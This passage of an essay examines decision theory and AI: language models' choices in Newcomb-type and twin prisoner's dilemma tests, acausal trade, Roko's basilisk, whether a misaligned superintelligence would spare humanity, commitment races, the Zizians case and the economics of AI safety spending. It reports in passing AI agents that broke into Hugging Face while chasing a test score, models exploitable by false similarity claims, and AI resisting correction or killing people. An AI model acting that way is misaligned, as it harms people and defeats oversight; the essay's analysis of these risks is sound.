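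It may also be unclear when two things follow the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" there, the two calculators do different calculations, but if it means "positive", they do the same one and write the answer differently. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which description is right. It is clear enough that two copies of a language model with the same prompt follow the same procedure, but it may not be clear whether two similar models do.

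### What it means to do better

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, explains his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his cases, a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save you from ruin. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers rarely target people who predictably refuse. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since you are already being blackmailed.

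Suppose ruin costs $100,000 and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, but by mistake also threatens one in a million of those who would refuse. Payers lose $1 each, and refusers lose ten cents on average. Refusers do better as a group, but everyone who is threatened does better by paying. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average. He thinks a better test is which theory gets better results across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them.

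A reader objected that if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, refusers never receive threats, so the cases where they do badly are impossible. Schwarz answered that all his examples allowed for mistakes. Neither side can prove its standard of success without assuming part of its own view.

Schwarz also objects that the theory requires you to suppose something mathematically impossible, namely that a procedure gives a different output from the one it actually gives. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from an impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no full account of how to reason from such suppositions. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended a later version of the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Philosophy*.

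Schwarz's most useful suggestion for AI designers is to change what the agent cares about rather than its decision theory. In his version of the prisoners' case, both get five years if they confess and one year if they stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose each cares as much about the other's sentence as about their own. If the other stays silent, staying silent too leads to two years in total instead of ten. If the other confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is then never the worse choice, even by causal decision theory. Likewise, a vengeful agent will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz admits that such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks the problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

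### Everyday cases and readable code

Soares has argued that situations like Newcomb's problem are everywhere, because people constantly reveal how they make decisions. A job candidate who will be bold in the interview tends to look confident from the start, and the interviewer responds to that. The interviewer seems to reward the candidate's later boldness in advance, much as the predictor rewards one-boxers.

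Ordinary causes explain this case better. The candidate resolves to be bold, which makes them look confident, and their confidence impresses the interviewer. A causal decision theorist would make the same resolution. A candidate who arrives without it and looks nervous can't improve that first impression by acting boldly later. The later act also gives them no new evidence about the impression they made, because they already know how nervous they feel. As with the craving in the smoking lesion problem, knowing your own state of mind often removes the correlation between the act and the outcome.

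Cooperation between AI systems may not require a new decision theory either, if they can read each other's code. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma for payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000, but each submits a program to play for it, and the programs can read each other. One agent submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. The other agent gets $1,000,000 for submitting the same program and at most $1,000 for submitting anything else. A causal decision theorist submits the same program, because doing so causes the first program to cooperate.

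That program is fragile, since one extra space in the other program's code would make it defect. A more robust program cooperates 1% of the time without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. Two such programs always cooperate, after an average of about a hundred nested simulations. A program that always defects gets only 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 against it. Other designs cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will.

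This works only if the agents can choose their programs in advance and verify that the code they read is the code that runs. Language models make this hard because, although two agents can check that they have the same weights (the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour), nobody can reliably tell from the weights what a model will do, and its instructions may be secret. The method also helps most when both sides want the same outcome. If they prefer different deals, each has a reason to commit to its own terms first.

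Ilya Shpitser, a causal inference researcher, once gave a talk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on solving puzzles like Newcomb's with causal graphs. In a comment in *All of IlyaShpitser's Comments + Replies*, he says he doesn't think this work is "interesting, or relevant for AI safety". He points to existing research that uses causal ideas to make models more robust and fairer, and thinks people who worry about the end of the world should look to climate change, pandemics and fascism. Another user, Chris Leong, asked why he had given the talk, then. The question is fair, but evidence that these puzzles affect what AI systems do would be a better reply.

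### How language models answer

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that understood decision theory better, and models that did better on general tests, were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM Is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* recounts this result and a test from June 2025 in which every model took one box. Its own test, from early 2026, added the smoking lesion problem, and the models chose to smoke. Functional decision theory recommends this combination of taking one box and smoking. But people have discussed both puzzles at length online, so the models may be repeating answers they learned in training.

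DTBench, the question set from Oesterheld and colleagues' 2024 work, is probably less affected by this, because most of its questions are original. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers, on which random guessing scores 40%, and 130 about a model's own attitudes. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which again found that more capable models favour evidential decision theory more. Some attitude questions are poor measures of which theory a model favours. *Opus 4.7 Part 1: The Model Card* gives the example of a question in which an assistant notices that a new AI agent will learn to act on causal decision theory. Asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer, Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That answer counts towards causal decision theory, but someone could give it without accepting the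 theory.

Kundu and colleagues tested choices as well as opinions by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and telling them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Without any mention of similarity, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of runs, and never at 100%. With ten runs per level, the 70% figure has a standard error of about 14 points, but chance is unlikely to explain the fall to zero.

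The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation was selfish. They rarely mentioned the total benefit to both players, and often argued that a similar player would probably make the same choice. Many treated the similarity score, b, as the probability that the choices would match. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 point to each player and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If the other player matches your choice with probability b and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1 on average and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better when b is above 50%. If the other player instead does the opposite of what you do whenever they don't match, defecting is worth 2 × (1 − b), and the threshold rises to 75%. The models usually made the first assumption and occasionally the second.

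The models cooperated about as often regardless of what the similarity score measured, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. A dishonest agent might therefore exploit some models by claiming to be similar to them.

Training can also push a model the other way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself with the payoffs from the last example. The researchers took 16 runs at a time, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose eight runs cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator scores 7/15 × 1 + 8/15 × (−1) = −0.07, and each defector scores 8/15 × 2 = 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though every run would score 1 if all cooperated and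 0 if all defected.

Kimi learned to defect, and it also became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 answers. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal decision theory and two moved the other way. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not have this training, each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 answers.

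This is a better reply to Shpitser than any thought experiment about boxes or bombs, because it shows that ordinary training methods can change how a model treats its copies and what it says about rational choice. But the result is small and comes from an artificial setting. The researchers think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games like these, and they don't know how large the effect would be in more realistic multi-agent training, or whether later training would easily undo it.

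## Acausal bargaining, Roko's basilisk and whether an AI would spare us

In acausal trade, the parties never interact. Each has only its own model of the other, unlike the language models that played the prisoner's dilemma for Kundu and colleagues, which knew that there was another player. The parties might be civilisations too far apart ever to exchange a signal. Some people hope that such trade would lead a misaligned AI to leave humanity alive. Others have feared a threat that works the same way, in which a future AI punishes people for what they failed to do before it existed.

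### How a trade without contact would work

Suppose civilisation A loves music and civilisation B loves forests. A can plant a forest in its own region at a cost of 1 unit, and B would value that forest at 10 units even though B will never see it. B can also fill a valley with music at a cost of 1 unit, which A would value at 10. If both do this, each gains 9 units. They can't make promises or check what the other did, so the trade would have to go like this:

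1. A works out that civilisations like B probably exist, and what they want.
2. A models how B decides, including how B models A.
3. A finds that the two decisions are correlated, because B is thinking about the same problem in much the same way.
4. A identifies a deal that both would accept.
5. A plants the forest and never learns whether B did its part.

Let p be the probability that B makes the music if A plants the forest, and p′ the probability if A doesn't. Under evidential decision theory, A should plant when:

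(p − p′) × 10 > 1

So A should plant only if the probability that B makes the music is more than ten percentage points higher when A plants than when it doesn't. If B makes music 95% of the time whatever A does, A should keep its unit. The result is similar under functional decision theory if the correlation comes from the two agents' decision procedures. Under causal decision theory, A never plants.

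The trade therefore works only if the agents can model each other very well. The programs in the previous section could read each other's code, whereas A has to infer B's reasoning from general theories about how civilisations develop. B's generosity also has to depend on what agents like A do, so it isn't enough for A to learn that B is generous. An agent that trusted a meaningless sign of similarity, as some language models did, would give its resources away for nothing.

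A and B also need the same idea of a fair deal. If A's region is a hundred times as large as B's, A may think both should give the same amount, while B thinks both should give the same share of what they have. On B's view, A owes a hundred times as much as B. They can't haggle, and having the same decision theory doesn't resolve this disagreement, because two agents can follow the same theory and still describe the bargain differently.

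A would also have to choose its partners. A universe large enough to contain B probably contains many other civilisations, some of which want deserts where B wants forests. A would need to weigh them by how common they are, how much they own and how likely they are to reciprocate. If the desert-lovers matched the forest-lovers in all these ways, planting a forest would gain A nothing. A superintelligent AI might handle these problems much better than people can, but nobody has shown that they are solvable even in principle.

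### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that turns acausal trade into a threat. The New Republic sums it up as "invent AI or be cast into hell". The premises are roughly these:

1. A superintelligent and generally benevolent AI will exist one day.
2. It would be better for the AI to exist sooner, because people die every day whom it could have saved.
3. People who expect the AI to punish them for not helping will work harder to create it.
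4. So the AI has a reason to punish everyone who knew of this argument and did not help. If they have died, it can punish simulated copies of them.
5. People today can predict that it will do so.
6. So anyone who has heard the argument should help to create the AI.

The fourth step is the weakest. By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help, and punishing them can't change the past. An AI that follows causal decision theory would see a cost and no benefit. (The frightened person doesn't need an unusual theory, since helping now would cause the AI to spare them later.)

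An AI that follows functional decision theory might still punish people if they had accurately modelled its decision, much as the predictor in Newcomb's problem models the person choosing. But here the predictors are people trying to model a machine that nobody has built. Their beliefs about it come from an internet post, and would be the same whether or not the real AI was going to punish anyone. Suppose their fear leads them to do work worth G to the AI, and punishing them reduces its payoff by k. The AI ends up with G − k if it punishes them and G if it doesn't. Punishment would be worthwhile only if people's fear depended on what the AI will actually do.

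Even if people could predict the AI, they could remove its incentive by ignoring the threat. Suppose the AI gains 10 units if someone gives in and pays 1 unit to punish someone who doesn't. If c is the probability that the person gives in, the threat is worth:

10c − (1 − c)

This is positive only when c is above 1/11, or about 9%. The AI only loses a unit by threatening someone who predictably never gives in. But refusing protects a person only if the AI judges people individually. If it has a single policy for everyone, whether the threat benefits it depends on the proportion of people who would give in. The less it loses by punishing, the smaller that proportion can be.

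The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager also applies to Roko's basilisk. One AI might punish people for building it recklessly, and another might punish everyone who had helped a competitor. Nobody has evidence that Roko's AI is the most likely of these. It is also hard to see why a benevolent AI would torture people for not helping to build it. Anyone who expected to create such an AI would have good reason to build a different one.

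Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, replied angrily to the post, deleted it along with the discussion, and banned the subject from the site for about five years. Some readers had found the idea distressing. The ban made the basilisk famous, and many people took it as a sign that Yudkowsky believed the argument. He later said he never had. He was angry because Roko seemed to think that just knowing about the idea put people in danger, and had published it anyway. He also worried that someone might find a version that worked, which would benefit nobody. In his original reply, he told Roko that thinking about such an AI in enough detail was the only thing that could give it a motive to carry out the threat.

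People sometimes mention the basilisk to make concern about AI risk look ridiculous. But someone who accepted the basilisk argument would try to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, which is the opposite of what most people worried about AI recommend.

### Soares on why trade would not save us

A more serious use of acausal trade concerns what happens if people lose control of a superintelligent AI. Suppose the AI is a paperclip maximiser and people are in its way. An alien civilisation or a luckier version of humanity might offer it something in exchange for sparing them. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches, and in some of these people may have aligned their AI. They could use some of their resources to make paperclips, on the understanding that the paperclip maximiser spares the people in its own branch.

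Soares argues that none of this should reassure us. He thinks people wrongly assume that agents who follow functional decision theory are friendly to one another. These agents cooperate when they gain from it, and in a prisoner's dilemma they will defect against someone who would cooperate no matter what. People who build a superintelligence without being able to tell how it will treat them are in the position of that unconditional cooperator. The superintelligence has no reason to give them anything in return for building it, because it already has that benefit.

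Soares also doubts that the survivors in other branches would gain from a trade. Imagine that they offer half of their universe for paperclips in return for half of the AI's universe for people. They could have kept half a universe for people simply by not making the offer. Whether the exchange helps them depends on how the value of a universe rises with the share that people get, which we can call x:

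| Value of a share x | Total without the trade | Total with the trade |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| √x | 1 | 1.41 |
| x² | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first row the survivors gain nothing, and any resources used to arrange the trade leave them worse off. They gain in the second row because the first people to live in a universe add more value than later ones. Soares thinks reality is closer to the third row, since people in one large universe can enjoy one another's company and people in two separate ones can't. That seems doubtful for such huge populations, because dividing two trillion people between two universes still leaves each person with far more companions than they could ever meet.

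He also objects that the survivors would not know which goal the AI in another branch had, since it might want gold obelisks instead of paperclips, so they would have to divide the resources they offered among many possible AIs. He asks why aliens, or anyone who might be simulating us, would spend their resources on humanity in particular when they could care about so many other things. He allows that survivors might devote a few stars to a mixture of likely AI goals, so that people in many other branches each get an asteroid to live on, but he considers this prospect shaky.

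### Greenblatt on a trillionth of the universe

Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Soares that decision theory won't give people a large share of the universe, but says the important question is whether they would get a tiny one. He thinks a misaligned AI is somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what people alive today want, and that Soares's objections to trading half a universe do not rule this out.

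Even a trillionth of the Sun's power output is about twenty times as much power as humanity uses now, and the AI might control billions of stars. Delay could be a bigger sacrifice than energy. If the AI expects ten billion equally good years, giving up a millionth of their value would allow a delay of 10,000 years, but giving up a trillionth would allow less than four days. An AI that could expand a month sooner by using up the Earth might therefore spare us at the upper end of Greenblatt's range but not at the lower end.

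Soares's objection about half a universe is much weaker at this scale. The survivors can create new people at home, but that doesn't save the particular people in another branch. If the survivors care about those people, they may think saving them is well worth a millionth of their own resources.

The variety of possible AIs matters less than it first appears. Suppose humanity survives in a proportion w of branches, and m different kinds of misaligned AI share the rest equally. The survivors give up a fraction g of their resources and divide it equally among the m goals. Each kind of AI then receives g × w/m, and it controls (1 − w)/m of the total. The largest fraction of its resources that it would be willing to spend on people is:

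(g × w/m) ÷ ((1 − w)/m) = g × w/(1 − w)

The number of kinds of AI doesn't affect how much each can give up to spare people, because having more kinds reduces both the resources each one receives and the number of branches in which it would spare them. If humanity survives in 20% of branches and gives up a millionth of its resources, each AI could give up a quarter of a millionth of its own without losing out, well within Greenblatt's range. This assumes that the survivors know which goals misaligned AIs tend to have. If 99% of what they gave went towards goals that no AI had, the figure would fall to 2.5 billionths.

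The calculation also assumes that the two decisions are correlated strongly enough, which nobody knows how to check. It works only for an AI with a goal that a distant party can help it achieve. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were trying to pass a test, and a civilisation in another branch could not have improved their score.

Greenblatt does not expect people to be well off even if the trade succeeds. An AI willing to use only a tiny fraction of its resources on us might still kill hundreds of millions of people in a conflict, or because it was racing against other misaligned AIs. It might then quickly round up most of the survivors and let them choose between being frozen and being killed. Even if everyone lived, the outcome would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost nearly all of its potential. The argument therefore lowers the probability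 of extinction more than it lowers p(doom).

An AI might also spare people simply because training left it with a very slight concern for their welfare. That concern might be enough when sparing them would take a trillionth of its resources. This possibility depends on how training works, and doesn't require trade or an unusual decision theory.

### The chance of being in a simulation

A related hope is that the AI would spare us in case it is being tested in a simulation. Survivors in another branch, or aliens, could simulate newly built AIs and reward those that show mercy. An AI that can't tell whether it is in such a simulation then has an ordinary causal reason to be merciful, like the simulated person in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem.

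Let s be the probability that the AI is in a simulation whose makers reward mercy, r the reward, and c the cost of sparing people if the world is real. Mercy is the better choice when:

s × r > (1 − s) × c

If sparing people uses a billionth of a universe and the reward is a millionth of one, the AI can expect to gain from sparing them as long as s is above about 0.1%. The makers have to give the reward in real paperclips, because simulated ones don't count for an AI that wants real ones.

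Someone who takes this argument seriously might propose that people promise now to run such simulations if they survive. The promise would be easy to make but not obviously credible. The simulations would have to fool a superintelligence about the physical world, which may be impossible or require enormous resources. They might need to cover only the period before the AI decides what to do with people, but the AI could delay that decision while it looked for evidence that it was in a simulation.

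Rival offers are again a problem, because other simulators might reward an AI for killing people or for using their atoms efficiently. Soares's question about why anyone would care about us in particular helps here, since survivors of our own history have a clear reason to reward mercy and few simulators have any reason to reward killing. But some civilisations may have values that we would find horrifying, and an AI that would spare people for a reward may also treat them badly for one.

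More broadly, Soares objects that this would no longer be a trade between humanity and the AI. People would have lost nearly everything of value in their universe and would be relying on the competence and compassion of strangers. The hope of rescue is an especially poor reason to build a dangerous AI now, since it depends on several guesses about beings whose existence nobody can confirm.

### Commitment races

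So far the parties have mostly wanted the same trade. Bargaining is harder when each side prefers a different one. Suppose two AIs with different goals must divide 100 units. Each can ask for an equal split or insist on 80. The first number in each cell goes to the first AI:

| | Second asks for an equal split | Second insists on 80 |
|---|---|---|
| First asks for an equal split | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
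| First insists on 80 | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

If both insist on 80, they fight and destroy everything they were fighting over. Game theorists call this kind of situation Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

Let y be the probability that the other AI asks for an equal split. Insisting on 80 is worth 80y, and asking for an equal split is worth 50y + 20(1 − y), so insisting is better when y is above 40%. If each AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will ask for an equal split, both insist and both get nothing, though neither has miscalculated. Intelligent agents may therefore still fight when they are uncertain about each other, even though any two agents who end up fighting could have found a deal that was better for both.

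An AI that could commit itself first, and prove it, would do better still. If the other side knows that the AI will insist on 80 whatever happens, its best response is to accept 20. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully, and to avoid learning what the other has done. This situation is called a commitment race. Greater intelligence may not help, because an AI that models its opponent in detail might discover that the opponent has already committed, leaving the AI better off giving in.

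Some commitments are foolish, such as a demand an agent makes before noticing an obviously fairer split. An agent can avoid these by asking what a wiser version of itself would have committed to at the start. But if each agent refuses to let the other's demand influence its own, they are still playing Chicken and may insist on incompatible amounts.

One proposed solution is to punish greed just enough to make it unprofitable. An AI that considers 50 units fair, but faces a demand for 80, could accept it with a probability of slightly less than 50/80, say 62%. The other side then gets 49.6 units on average, so it would have done better to ask for 50. The two sides still have to agree on what is fair. If one sincerely believes that it deserves 70 because it contributed more, and the other accepts that demand with a probability of just under 50/70, they fight about 29% of the time. An opponent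 that committed to its demand without considering how others would respond won't be deterred.

AI systems that can read each other's code still have to settle which deal to choose, and they can more easily prove that they have made an aggressive commitment. Conflict between them is therefore a possible danger even without acausal trade. For example, two companies' negotiating agents could get into a commitment race through ordinary messages.

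The outcome of Roko's threat also depends on who commits first. A person who refuses all threats does well if the other side notices this before making one, but both lose if the other side has already committed to punishing everyone who refuses.

### The Zizians

Some people have linked these ideas to real violence. The Zizians, a group of mostly young computer scientists, take their name from Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, whom authorities describe as their leader. WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that they appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and artificial intelligence, and that six deaths since 2022 have links to the group. LaSota rejects the name and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult.

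Two of the six who died were themselves members. The following charges relate to the deaths:

| Deaths | Who faces charges | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member, during an attack on the landlord Curtis Lind in California, 2022 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack | Courts have repeatedly postponed the trial |
| Curtis Lind, killed later | Maximilian Snyder | Case pending |
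| Rita and Richard Zajko, in Pennsylvania, 2022 | Their daughter Michelle Zajko | She denies killing them |
| David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member, in Vermont, 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, over Maland's death | She has pleaded not guilty |

The information on the California cases comes from WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. All of these are charges, and the court coverage reports no convictions for any of the deaths. The Pennsylvania prosecutor says in WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* that he has no "smoking gun" but many separate pieces of evidence, including matching shell casings. He also says he doesn't know who else took part.

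Court records allege that Youngblut fired at the agents without warning during a traffic stop, and that other agents shot Bauckholt when he tried to draw a gun. Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of why the agents stopped the car, saying the agents already knew that Bauckholt's visa was valid (NEPM, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, 2026). She could face the death penalty if a jury convicts her. A September hearing was the first in her case for more than a year (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

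LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank face state charges in Maryland of trespassing and illegal gun and drug possession. LaSota also faces a federal gun charge and a Pennsylvania charge of obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths. None of the charges reported against her is for killing anyone. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reports that she will act as her own lawyer in the federal case.

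The New Republic claims that Roko's basilisk "spawned" the group. LaSota wrote on her blog about the basilisk and about timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, but the court coverage doesn't connect the killings to either. It describes an attack on a landlord, a daughter estranged from her parents, and a traffic stop, all of which can be explained without decision theory.

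A member may have come to believe that they must never give in to a threat, whatever the cost. But functional decision theory recommends refusing a threat because the other side predicts the refusal. A police officer who stops a car hasn't modelled the driver's decision procedure, so the driver's secret resolution to fight won't deter the stop. The theory also doesn't recommend attacking a landlord or killing one's parents. Thousands of people have read the same arguments on LessWrong without becoming violent, so the arguments alone can't explain what happened, though some members may have used them to justify refusing to back down.

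## Choosing AI policy without the wagers

A government can decide whether to pay for AI safety research without a theory of acausal threats or an estimate of how many people could live in space. Regulators already decide how much to spend on preventing deaths from cars, drugs and polluted air, mostly by comparing a measure's cost with its benefits to people now alive. Some economists have applied the same method to AI.

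### What a 1% risk of death is worth

US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Figures of this kind come from what people will pay for small changes in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). Someone who faces a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe should be willing to pay up to this much to remove it:

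0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

American GDP per person is about $85,000, so $100,000 is more than a year's output per person. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP per person (Jones says 5%). His calculation gives no weight to future generations. For comparison, he notes that Covid-19 carried a mortality risk of around 0.3% and that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

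The $100,000 is worth paying only if it removes the whole risk, so Jones also has to assume how well safety spending works. In his baseline case, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Across many combinations of assumptions, the best level of spending averages above 8% of GDP a year. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, except when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

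The larger figures fail a simple cost-benefit check. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person but costs $85,000. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000. The model seems to weigh ten years of safety work against only one year's lost consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption count, Jones's baseline assumptions don't justify any spending.

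His more modest conclusion holds up better. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs $8,500 a person, so it has to lower the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. The share of the risk that it must remove depends on how large the risk is:

| Risk over the decade | Share that the spending must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 85% |
| 1% | 8.5% |
| 3% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 0.85% |

Under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, this spending would remove about 3.3% of the risk, so it is worthwhile if the risk over the decade is above roughly 2.5%. At a risk of 1%, it is worthwhile only if safety work is more than twice as effective as he assumes. Jones's published chapter keeps the conclusion that spending 1% of GDP is usually justified, but he says in Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school that he can't give the exact number.

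Effectiveness is probably the weakest input, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of research removes. The value of a life is also uncertain when the risks are this large. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death may not have $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, and a payment that large would hurt them far more than a hundred $1,000 payments spread over a lifetime.

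Jones assumes people will develop AI anyway and asks only what to spend on making it safer. Anyone evaluating a policy that delays AI also has to count the benefits people lose by waiting. In earlier work, Jones found that if AI reduces mortality, fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking, a result similar to Bostrom's in his paper on timing. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of that work, adds the options of pausing to improve safety and of growing richer without advanced AI. Both weaken the case for accepting high risk, because the alternative to launching AI now is no longer permanent stagnation.

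### What governments should pay

Thornley, who devised the example of God's coin, and the researcher Carl Shulman make a similar case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They object that the usual longtermist argument proves too much. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, governments should require extreme sacrifices from people today for minuscule reductions in risk. Most voters would not accept this, so a democratic government can't base its policy on the argument.

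They start instead from the risk to Americans now alive. Using Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, they combine a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

If the risk of a global catastrophe is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade. A global catastrophe here means one that kills at least five billion people, out of a population of up to nine billion. Each American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next ten years, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. AI accounts for a little over half of that 1%, or roughly 0.6%.

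If a set of policies lowered the decade's risk of such a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 190,000 American lives in expectation, worth $1.9 trillion at $10 million each. The United States could then justify a very large programme without counting the benefits to foreigners or people not yet born. Someone who rejects Ord's 10% can still accept much of this argument, because the policies include better laboratory safety and prototype vaccines, which would also save lives in a pandemic unrelated to AI.

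Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy of this kind would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. This would hold if cheap measures remove most of the risk, because a longtermist policy would then add little. If AI can be made safe only at enormous expense, the longtermist policy could reduce risk by much more. Shulman and Thornley would have governments pay for measures that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, only as much as present citizens are willing to.

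Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, count future well-being too, but at a discount. They divide p(doom) into four parts. The first, p₁, is the probability that AI able to do every economically valuable task arrives. Next, p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions, and p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing. Finally, p₄ is the probability that an AI whose goals are good at first goes wrong later and resists correction. Then:

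p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each of the four parts has a probability of 50%, p(doom) is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner admit that their own numbers for the parts are rough guesses. They conclude that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and that the world currently spends far too little.

This calculation uses two ideas from the disputed arguments, instrumental convergence and unbounded utility. Growiec and Prettner expect AI to take control partly because of instrumental convergence, so anyone who doubts that argument will choose lower values for p₂ and p₃. Unbounded utility here favours building AI. If extra consumption keeps adding to people's well-being without limit, the promise of enormous wealth can outweigh the risk of extinction, much as the size of the mugger's promised reward outweighs its tiny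 probability. Growiec and Prettner consider this assumption unrealistic, and even under it their planner would pay a lot for safety.

### Preparing for many kinds of harm

Narayanan and Kapoor think p(doom) is too unreliable to guide policy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University, recommends measures that would help in many possible futures, an approach they call resilience. The vaccines on Shulman and Thornley's list are an example, because they limit the damage whether a pathogen comes from a terrorist with an AI assistant, a laboratory accident or a bat.

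The essay's main premise is that society will have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building a product with it, and getting people to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took about 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, and failures like this make doctors and regulators cautious.

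Regulators can also respond as problems appear. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices fell suddenly, and automated trading probably contributed. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall suddenly, and these are useful without anyone having to predict a crash's exact cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic controls because these would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A rule that let only two or three licensed companies build advanced models, for example, might be sensible if any other developer could destroy the world. Otherwise, it would hand those companies enormous power and worsen the inequality that new technologies often bring. As a review on the legal website Jotwell points out, the objection leaves room for laws against harms that AI does now, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

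Some events of 2026 count against Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI's risks come mainly from deploying it, and that how fast companies improve their methods therefore matters less. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing and did damage without any customer having adopted them. Slow adoption by hospitals also gives little protection against criminals, who can use AI without a regulator's approval.

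Defenders have had less time than the essay suggests in other areas too. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports that the US government and companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have called for a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. He thought the situation was still unclear, but warned that AI would break things in ways nobody had considered. Stronger encryption is a typical resilience measure, but rushing such measures causes problems too. Some of the outages he lists in *AI #195* happened because organisations had to patch their systems quickly.

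None of this shows that resilience is the wrong policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. The argument is that defenders can't safely slow down if adversaries are getting better at attacking. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan sums up his advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". Promoting diffusion is harder to defend for the most capable hacking tools, since spreading them helps attackers as well as the people who repair software.

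Resilience also relies on someone surviving a failure to recover from it and add safeguards such as circuit breakers. Vaccines and secure networks make an AI catastrophe less likely to kill everyone, because they remove some of the ways it could do so, but nobody can recover if one does.

### Avoiding the worst case

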